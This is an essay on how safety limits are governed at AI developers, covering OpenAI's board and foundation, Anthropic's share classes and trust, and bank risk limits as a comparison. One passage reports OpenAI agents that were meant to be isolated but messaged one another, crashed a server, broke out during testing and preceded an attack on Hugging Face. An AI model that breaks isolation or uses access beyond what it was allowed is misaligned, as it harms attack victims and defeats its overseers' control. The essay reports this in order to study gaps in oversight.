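OpenAI's board had much broader legal power than Ben & Jerry's. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 its board moved the staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary and elected their own successors. OpenAI told investors in writing that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation," and that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

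In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. On November 17, the board dismissed Altman and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the subsidiary, had only a few minutes' notice.

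Investors could not outvote the directors, so they pressed them to change their minds. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return, and Microsoft applied pressure privately. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission." That was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it is unlikely to have reassured people whose jobs and savings were at stake.

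On November 19 the directors replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path" to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had helped remove Altman and now publicly regretted doing so.

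Even without Sutskever, three of the four remaining directors could have refused. But they would have controlled a company with about 70 employees that depended on Microsoft's servers, and most of the company's former staff would have worked for Microsoft. On November 22 the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Every director who had dismissed him except D'Angelo left the board.

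The directors had the legal right to choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work for that person. Their position was worse because the dismissal had put the employee share sale at risk. They had nothing to offer employees in its place, and their public statement gave no specific incident that might have persuaded employees to accept the loss.

The directors may not have been defending a safety limit. According to news reports, they worried that Altman was releasing products too quickly, but they also believed he had misled the board, which learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. He had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The board did not try to block a particular model, and employees who refused to lose a popular chief executive might have accepted a two-month delay to a release.

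### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Investors had made large sums conditional on a restructuring, but OpenAI also needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee nonprofits that are incorporated or hold charitable assets in their states. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on October 28.

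The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. Under the old terms, all profit above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone. The 26 percent stake was worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation now has valuable shares even if profits never reach the old cap, but it will receive a much smaller part of the profits if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily successful.

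The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove any of them. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a twelve-month period if holders of two-thirds of the remaining votes agree, but the foundation then chooses the replacements. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors.

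OpenAI's charter requires directors making decisions about safety and security to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." If a delay would prevent serious harm but cost $5 billion in profit, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh the harm against the lost profit, but OpenAI's directors may not count the loss. The charter also protects them from liability for following this rule.

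However, directors who want to release a model can usually find a reason related to the mission. They might argue that users would otherwise turn to a less careful rival, or that the foundation could spend its share of the profits on medical research. The rule should exclude the value of the foundation's shares, since the foundation is a stockholder, but a director could reply that curing diseases also benefits humanity. Directors can therefore still choose the more profitable option under the rule, as long as they don't openly give profit as their reason.

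The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the company more directly. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee could require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. A separate contract between the company and the foundation also gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its members regularly get.

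The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI therefore has an outside enforcer that Ben & Jerry's lacked, though Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will always have the motivation, resources or political influence to act.

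OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum by itself, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over it. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. During that time the attorney general can demand information and hire experts at the foundation's expense. But the memorandum does not require California's consent, so although investors cannot take the Class N shares from the foundation, a future foundation board could choose to give them up.

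Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list on the stock market at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion worth from Microsoft. If OpenAI's board faced Microsoft in a crisis again, it could at least look for another supplier.

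Not For Private Gain is a campaign by advocates who criticized OpenAI's restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the nonprofit's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would keep the foundation independent and got no response.

### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026, in Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking the agreement on which OpenAI was founded. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused delays at other times, and that no one had pushed back. A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, according to Gioino, and the foundation remained in control of the restructured company.

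This is encouraging, because the committee delayed models without causing a crisis like the one in November 2023. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, or for how long. If each delay lasted only a few days, the company had little reason to object. Kolter's testimony therefore does not show what would happen if the committee held back a major model for six months while a rival took OpenAI's customers.

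Not For Private Gain (2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face to question how closely the committee supervises OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, but they had been exchanging messages since May 12, 2026. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to a test of the agents but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later, and the attack followed that month.

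OpenAI had the committee oversee the investigation afterward, but has not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so outsiders do not know whether the committee must approve such internal tests. A power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because the agents broke out during testing.

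The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Under the California memorandum, the company must provide the foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization," even though the foundation's committee can veto a release.

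The committee members' independence is also limited. In early September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to name a second foundation-only director by late October but had not yet done so. In July, it had appointed two new directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. They may be conscientious, but they have to supervise their own companies' supplier.

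The law may not fill these gaps. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB-53. According to Not For Private Gain, this document leaves out the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level. If so, OpenAI could break that promise without violating the document that California can enforce with fines. The committee might then be the only body outside the company's management with a clear mandate to enforce the promise.

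### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because guardians gain nothing personally by defending a mission, while the founders, employees and suppliers around them gain a great deal from growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that a drift toward profit may be inevitable even at companies with unusual boards.

Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but warn that guardians can also do too much. A company can reward managers for higher profits, but it cannot measure benefits to humanity well enough to reward guardians in the same way. Guardians whom investors cannot remove therefore follow only their own view of the mission. They may take a drastic step that hurts investors and backfires, a danger Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk."

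In two cases, boards that could overrule investors seem not to have got the outcome they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the occupied territories, but Avi Zinger, the company's Israeli licensee, now has permanent rights to sell there. OpenAI's directors apparently wanted a more cautious company, but Sam Altman stayed as chief executive while most of them left, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later founded competitors.

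Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's current directors to repeat this soon. Rivals have caught up, so the public gains less when OpenAI alone holds back a model, and engineers could take a blocked project elsewhere. The foundation's grants also depend on the company's value. With a 26 percent stake, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion if a decision reduced that value by $5 billion. In the short term, the directors are therefore more likely to do too little. But no one in 2000 would have predicted that Ben & Jerry's board would fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and OpenAI's future directors could also act in ways no one expects now.

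Two failures are too few to estimate how often guardians fail. Successful interventions are also easier to miss than failures. Ben & Jerry's board made its claim about the Waterbury factory public only when it sued Unilever, and Kolter described the two delays only because he testified at a trial. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such arrangements can work for long periods, perhaps indefinitely.

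It is also unclear how much harm the guardians did. OpenAI's investors risked losing everything for five days, but within three months employees were selling their shares at a far higher valuation than the year before. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter accept that the board may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety, but argue that the damage was the same whatever the motive. This is true of the danger to investors, but whether the directors defeated their own purpose depends on what that purpose was. If they mainly wanted a chief executive they could trust, we can learn less from the episode about how guardians defend safety.

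In both cases, the guardians failed because someone else could undo their decision. Unilever could transfer the Israeli business, and Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff. If the guardians had been able to prevent those moves, they might have achieved their aims, though at an even greater cost to investors. The two cases also support a narrower lesson, that guardians should not give orders they cannot enforce. A committee that delays one release needs much less cooperation from employees than a board that replaces the chief executive.

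Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's solution, which lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. This would protect investors from a reckless board, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it could discourage guardians from defending an expensive safety limit. They also think guardians at one or two companies would do little for the public, because rivals without guardians would quickly take up the profitable projects those companies abandoned.

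Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he does not identify the dispute or say who hired him. This is a reason for more caution about contested judgments, such as the claim that Ben & Jerry's board went beyond the company's historical social mission. It does not make the argument wrong, and most of the events are on public record.

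### Foundation-owned companies

Foundations and trusts control many successful companies without such open conflict. Fried and Reiter do not count these companies as evidence that OpenAI's structure will work, because most of them either have no outside investors or have a mission that depends on making money.

| Company | Who controls it | Outside investors | How profit affects the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
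| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Yes | Pays for a school |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | Yes | Pays for research and humanitarian work |
| Bosch | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes | No | Pays for charitable work |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust with all the votes | No | Goes to a nonprofit that holds the other shares |
| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints all the directors | Yes | Pays for grants, but may require releases that endanger the mission |

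Control by a foundation can protect a company well from investors. At the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, it deters takeover bids and makes campaigns by activist hedge funds almost impossible. But the foundation's goals include providing a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business, and it needs the company's dividends to fund medical research, so it wants the company to do well for much the same reasons as outside shareholders.

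Hershey's trustees have an even clearer duty to protect the company's income, because they need it to support the school. If they appointed directors who gave up profit for unrelated causes, they would be failing the school. OpenAI's foundation also needs money for its grants, but its mission may require it to give up some of that money to protect people who own no shares.

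## Charter terms, share classes and contracts: the case of Anthropic

Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's board by transferring a business the board had no power to keep. To make a safety limit sturdier, a company can write it into the charter, require a supermajority to change it, give one class of shares a veto, or commit to it in a contract with an outsider. Delaware law allows all four, but judges accept some restrictions in a charter that they would strike down in a private agreement. Anthropic relies mainly on special classes of shares, and its listing in November 2026 changed who can overrule whom.

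### Four ways to lock in a limit

A developer's charter could forbid releasing any model above a certain capability level until an outside evaluator approves its safeguards. Delaware's corporate statute lets a charter restrict directors' powers. It also lets a clause depend on outside facts, such as an evaluator's test result, if the charter clearly explains how those facts take effect. The ban would therefore start when the evaluator reported its result, without a decision by anyone at the company. If the directors released the model anyway, a shareholder could ask the Court of Chancery to stop them.

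The board and a majority of the voting power can normally remove the clause by amending the charter. This takes longer than rewriting a safety framework, but a group that controls both the board and most of the votes can do it without anyone else's agreement.

A supermajority rule raises the vote required for a change. If the founders hold 60 percent of the votes and the charter requires 80 percent, they need half of the other shareholders' votes as well. Shareholders who do not vote count against the change, because the percentage is based on all outstanding shares. The founders cannot repeal the rule first with a smaller vote, because the statute requires the same 80 percent for repeal.

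A supermajority requirement also makes bad limits hard to change. A test of dangerous capabilities that works in 2026 could be useless by 2028. The company could lock in only the duty to have a limit and let an outside body update the details, but the limit's strength would then depend on that body.

A company can also issue a special class of shares whose holder must approve certain decisions. Delaware law gives such a class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. However, in *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Court of Chancery held that such a vote did not cover a merger that changed the shares' rights. Careful lawyers therefore extend the veto to mergers, as OpenAI's lawyers did for the foundation's Class N shares.

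Finally, the company can sign a contract with an outsider, such as an insurer, a large customer or a government. Investors cannot vote to cancel it, and the outsider can sue if the company breaks it. But a customer that lost nothing from an early release could recover little, and courts refuse to enforce a fixed payment that works as a penalty. So the contract would need to let the outsider ask a judge to stop the release, and the outsider would have to hear about the release in time.

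Anthropic has already signed binding contracts for computing power, but not for safety. Its suppliers have a strong reason to enforce those contracts because they are owed hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas few outsiders have a comparable reason to enforce a safety limit.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can agree to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | Shareholders | The board and a majority of the votes |
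| Supermajority rule | Shareholders | The board and the larger majority |
| Veto share | The holder of the share | The holder, by consenting or giving up the share |
| Contract with an outsider | The outsider | The company and the outsider |

### Why a board cannot sign away its judgment

Section 141(a) of the statute puts the board in charge of the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Future directors need the same authority as current ones, so judges are suspicious when a board uses an agreement or a resolution to restrict its successors.

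Quickturn, a company that made equipment for testing chip designs, tried to limit its future directors' power during a takeover fight. The bidder, Mentor Graphics, planned to replace the directors with people who would remove Quickturn's poison pill. The existing directors adopted a rule that would stop a newly elected board from removing the pill for six months if doing so would help a bidder. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down the rule because it took away a basic power of the new directors and nothing in the charter authorized that. An AI developer's board would probably face the same objection if it barred future boards from weakening its safety framework for five years.

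In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the directors of NCS, a struggling pharmacy company, had agreed to a merger and promised to put it to a shareholder vote even if a better offer arrived. Two shareholders with most of the votes had already committed to vote yes. Omnicare then offered more than twice as much. By three votes to two, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors could not make the first deal certain to succeed, and should have kept a way out in case their duties required it. The ruling is about mergers, but it suggests that a safety contract is more likely to survive in court if it includes a narrow exit for extreme circumstances, though a future board could exploit that exit.

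The problem arose at the investment bank Moelis & Company in a form closer to a safety veto. Before its 2014 listing, the bank agreed not to take 18 kinds of action, covering most of what a board does, without the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis. In February 2024, Laster ruled that these consent rights were invalid because they moved the board's powers to a shareholder by private contract. He added that the bank could lawfully have given its founder much the same veto through its charter, as a right attached to a special class of shares. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling in January 2026 because the pension fund that sued had waited too long. It did not decide whether the consent rights were lawful.

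By then Delaware's legislators had changed the law anyway. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has let a company promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of someone who need not be a shareholder. The board decides what the company should get in return, and shareholders do not vote on the contract. The contract cannot contradict the charter or include anything that would be illegal in a charter. Directors keep their fiduciary duties when they sign it.

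A developer could now sell one share to a safety nonprofit and promise not to release any model above a certain level without an independent evaluator's consent. The nonprofit could sue to enforce the promise. But the company and the nonprofit could also agree to cancel the contract, and a new board might press the nonprofit to do so. Investors can use the same law for the opposite purpose. A company desperate for money might promise a large shareholder that it will not delay a major release for more than a month without the shareholder's consent.

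### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic put its main protections into its share classes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes five classes of common stock. The public could buy only Class A. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) compares the structure to that of the New York Times, where the Ochs-Sulzberger family holds most of a class of shares that elects about 70 percent of the directors.

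| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | General matters, one vote per share | Yes | No set end |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No | Can outlast Class F; has its own rules for amendment |
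| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No | After too few founders remain, or if their company dissolves |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No | When Class F ends |

The Class F share keeps 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The founders could sell all their other shares and still keep the Class F share. Each founder also currently holds Class A shares carrying about 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express. If all seven vote these shares and the Class F share the same way, they control about 61 percent of the vote.

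A simple majority of the founders usually directs the share, so four people can decide most shareholder votes at Anthropic, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can decide votes at Meta alone. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no vote on the share.

The seven founders could also deadlock if one leaves or abstains and the other six split evenly. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, the Class F vote then generally follows the Class A votes in proportion, as long as enough founders took part. Public shareholders could therefore decide the result.

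The Class F share lasts until fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes the share back without payment 450 days later. Four founders could leave without triggering this, and any two of the remaining three would then control 50.1 percent of the votes under the usual majority rule.

Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders decide general matters and elect the directors that the trust does not. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If Class A shareholders elected three of seven directors, one in each group, a hostile investor could replace only one of them a year and would still face a majority elected by the trust.

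### How the trust can lose its power

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair.

The trust's only strong power is to elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. It does not set a capability threshold, approve releases or give orders to managers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. The trustees would have to appoint directors who were willing to dismiss him.

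That power is much weaker if the trust leaves a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May and was still vacant on October 7, weeks before the listing. The other directors were the Amodei siblings, one director elected by preferred shareholders, and three trust appointees. A fourth appointee would have let the trust's directors outvote the other three, but with the seat empty the board could split three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break the tie.

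Under the 2023 design, the shareholder majority needed to strip the trust of its power would grow over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company would need a stronger commitment as its technology became more powerful. The same account calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment," which helps explain why its designers wanted a way out. It was still in place in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) covered Fried and Reiter's paper.

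The power to dissolve the trust without its consent was not in Anthropic's charter. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version, concluded that the Class T shares would last forever unless the trust agreed to convert them. The September 2026 charter also required the trust's consent, along with supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published by October 7. Outsiders could read about this power for three years without being able to check how large a majority it required.

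The listing gave employees a say in whether to overrule the trust. According to thezvi, they and the founders can now do so by acting together. The founders cannot do it alone, because their 50.1 percent covers only general matters and the employees vote separately through Class E. The founders also cannot easily strip the trust of its shares by amending the charter. The board would normally have to propose the amendment, and Delaware law gives Class T its own vote on changes that would harm its rights.

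Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. This weakens the financial motive somewhat, because an employee who has pledged most of their shares gains little personally if the price rises. They might still want a higher price for the charities' sake. The rule also gives the most influence to employees who had many shares to pledge, probably those who joined early and know the founders well.

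OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on a similar kind of conflict. A vote could settle it with less chaos, but it also means the trustees must consider how popular a costly decision would be with staff before they make it.

The override in its present form ends once the founders have left, because Class E ends when Class F does. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission got it, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

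### Three disputes over one model

If Anthropic delayed a powerful model by six months and its public shareholders wanted it released, they would almost certainly fail to force the release. The directors decide when to release a model, and the trust elects most of them. Through their Class F share, the founders decide the election of the remaining directors and the outcome of any shareholder proposal. Protos quotes the prospectus as warning that Class A holders cannot change such results "regardless of how they vote."

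If Amazon and Google sold their Class N shares, the buyers would usually get votes, but the founders would keep their 50.1 percent. Public shareholders would have their best chance of influence if the founders deadlocked. Even then, public shareholders could elect only a minority of the board, and a successful proposal would usually be advisory. They can still push down the price by selling their shares.

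Now suppose the founders want to release the model and the trust objects. The founders have a practical advantage, because Amodei runs the company and the trustees may not learn of the plan until late. The trust can replace any of its directors who support the release. It can't tell the new directors how to vote, since they owe their duties to the company, but it can choose people who take the risk seriously. If those directors form a majority, they can order Amodei to wait and replace him if he refuses. Anthropic keeps its models on servers it controls, so they could also order him to withdraw a model already released.

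At this point the trust has won under its Class T rights, but the founders can still overrule it if enough employees agree to help them. The result then depends on staff opinion during a crisis, when both sides would be making their case and a delay might be hurting the share price. The trust's majority may also be less secure than it looks, because thezvi describes one of its board seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trust needed someone else's agreement to fill that seat, it would be sure of only three directors out of seven.

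In the last case, the trustees want the model released and the founders want to wait. Trustees with no shares have little reason to rush, but they might believe the model could speed up medical research or help defend against a rival country's cyberattacks. They can appoint directors who will order the release. The Class F share does not help the founders in this case either, because it carries no vote on the trust's directors.

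The founders could still appeal to the employees, and this time the override would protect the delay. Employees also know how to train and run the model, so the board might struggle to find people to release it over their objections. The founders are therefore more likely to win this dispute than the previous one. In both cases, Anthropic's structure gives the advantage to whichever side can persuade the staff, whether that side is being careful or reckless.

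None of these rules contains a safety limit. Anthropic's capability thresholds are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the company replaced that policy's pledge to pause without a shareholder vote. The share classes make it difficult for investors to replace the people who run Anthropic, but those people can still change the policy themselves.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may cost them money. NDTV Profit reports that pursuing its public benefit purpose could lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* also reports a warning that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders. The structure could also block a merger or takeover bid that those shareholders would like.

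These warnings make a lawsuit harder to win, since a shareholder suing over a delay could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility. But like the other risk warnings in the prospectus, they do not commit Anthropic to any delay.

Anthropic does not promise in its prospectus to slow down alone, and by the newsletter thezvi's reading, the document also describes a reason to hurry. The company plans to use its models to help build better ones, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. According to the newsletter, the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

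Amodei's promise on the day of the listing sounded firmer. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. The two statements can both be true, since Anthropic might hold back a model it considers unsafe while refusing to slow its research in general. But that would be hard to do if Anthropic needed the unsafe model to build the next one. Amodei also did not say who would judge whether Anthropic was confident enough.

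### Whether founder control protects safety

The optimistic view is that founder control protects Anthropic's safety decisions from hedge funds, hostile bidders and the rest of the market. If the founders care more about safety than the average shareholder, giving them control should lead to more caution. They left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety, and Anthropic describes them in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission."

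On the pessimistic view, nobody can hold the founders to a limit they want to break. Protos complains that shareholders have to take the founders' suitability on faith. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who could say no when safety and profit conflict. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group.

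Public shareholders have little power on either view. The disagreement is about whether the founders need someone to restrain them. At the first-day closing price, each founder's remaining shares and options were worth roughly $23 billion before the cost of exercising the options. A release that raised Anthropic's value by 5 percent would therefore make each of them more than $1 billion richer on paper, before their pledged donations. They could also want a risky release in good faith, to stay ahead of a less careful rival.

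The trust is the only internal body with both the independence and the formal power to stop them. Trustees with no shares gain nothing from a release, and the founders alone cannot dismiss them. This is an improvement over a company in which one founder controls everything. But almost everyone who could help overrule the trust works for Anthropic, and most of them own its shares, so enough of them acting together could waive a limit that they would profit from breaching.

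The trustees may also be the wrong people to judge a dangerous model. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the October filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience with products that can kill people, but both directors would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them what a model can do.

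The trust, which is meant to give outsiders control of Anthropic's board, elects a majority of its directors. Under Nasdaq's rules, this makes Anthropic a controlled company, so it does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. That requirement limits insiders' influence over the board, and Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

### What the listing price shows

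Investors bought the shares eagerly despite these warnings. Anthropic priced the offering at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). It had been marketing the shares at $70 to $78, and orders came to nearly seven times the number available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The banks running the sale then bought all 147 million extra shares Anthropic had offered them, as Anthropic announced two days later. At $83 each, those shares brought in another $12.2 billion before fees.

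This shows that investors will fund a company whose founders and trustees can overrule them. Fried had wondered whether OpenAI's structure would make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, and Anthropic's structure did not prevent a record sale. But investors in Anthropic have to trust founders who own billions of dollars of the same shares, while investors in OpenAI would have to trust a foundation whose directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions.

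The share price does not show how much investors dislike Anthropic's structure, because nobody can buy shares in an identical company with ordinary voting rights. Anthropic might have sold its shares for more without the trust. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that the valuation of about $1.5 trillion was below the $2 trillion people had discussed months earlier. But technology shares had fallen in the meantime, and The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that Anthropic went from a second-quarter operating profit to a third-quarter loss. Either could explain the difference.

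Even a worried investor might have paid almost the full price. If investors saw a 5 percent chance that a safety delay would cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, that risk would reduce the value of a share by only 1 percent, or 83 cents. On the first day, the price fell by more than $14, from $111.50 at the open to just over $97 at the close. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, adds that US share indexes were at seven-month lows that day. A discount of 83 cents would be impossible to detect in such a market.

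Investors could have paid the same price whether they expected the trust to stop a dangerous release or never to act. Some later buyers will not have considered the question. Bankers and investors expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100 quickly, and funds that track the index must then buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the trustees.

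## Risk limits and risk officers inside banks

Anthropic's share classes determine who runs the company, but whoever is in charge still sets its safety limits. Banks have long faced a similar problem. Traders who are paid bonuses on profits often want to take more risk than the bank will accept, so banks set numerical limits and have other employees check that traders stay within them. These limits are internal rules, which a bank can rewrite much as OpenAI can rewrite its framework. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, raised its limits and changed how it measured risk against them while one group of traders was heading for a loss of about $6.2 billion.

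### How a bank runs a limit

The board first approves a risk appetite, a statement of how much the bank is prepared to lose in pursuit of profit. It might decide that trading may lose no more than $2 billion in a very bad year. Senior managers then divide that sum among the bank's businesses, and then among its trading desks, as limits that a computer can check every evening. A desk might have one limit on its likely loss in a day, another on how much of any one company's debt it can hold, and a third on what it would lose in a repeat of the 2008 crash.

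Risk managers, who do not work for the traders, calculate each desk's exposure. If a desk goes over a limit, a notice goes to the head of the desk and to the person who signed the limit. The desk must reduce its position or ask for a temporary exception. A senior risk manager can approve a small exception, but the chief risk officer and the chief executive control the largest limits, and serious breaches go to a board committee.

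Software at a bank detects a breach by comparing two numbers, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether one has happened. People at the bank still decide how to respond to the breach.

One of the most common measures is value at risk (VaR), the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. A one-day VaR of $95 million at 95 percent confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose on those days. It also depends on a model of how prices move, so switching models can change the figure even if the bank's positions stay the same.

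### JPMorgan's London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion, mostly deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The positions became so large that other traders called Bruno Iksil, who traded them from London, the "London Whale." In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed how the portfolio lost money, using emails, phone recordings and bank records. In the first three months of 2012, the portfolio's net size tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion.

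Between January 1 and April 30, the bank's monitoring detected more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and of its advisories, which are warning levels that do not require action.

In mid-January the office went over its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. John Hogan, the chief risk officer, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The office told them a better model was on its way. The bank's Model Review Group approved that model on January 30, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without the office selling anything and left the traders room to take on more risk.

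JPMorgan's own investigation, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), found errors in the new model. Staff ran it by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The office had also pressed the reviewers to finish quickly. JPMorgan withdrew the model in May. The bank had reported in April that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. Under the old model, it was $129 million.

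The spreadsheet error may have been an honest mistake, and the staff may have believed that the old model exaggerated the risk. But people look harder for faults in a measurement when it restricts what they can do. If the old model had understated the risk, the traders probably would not have rushed to replace it.

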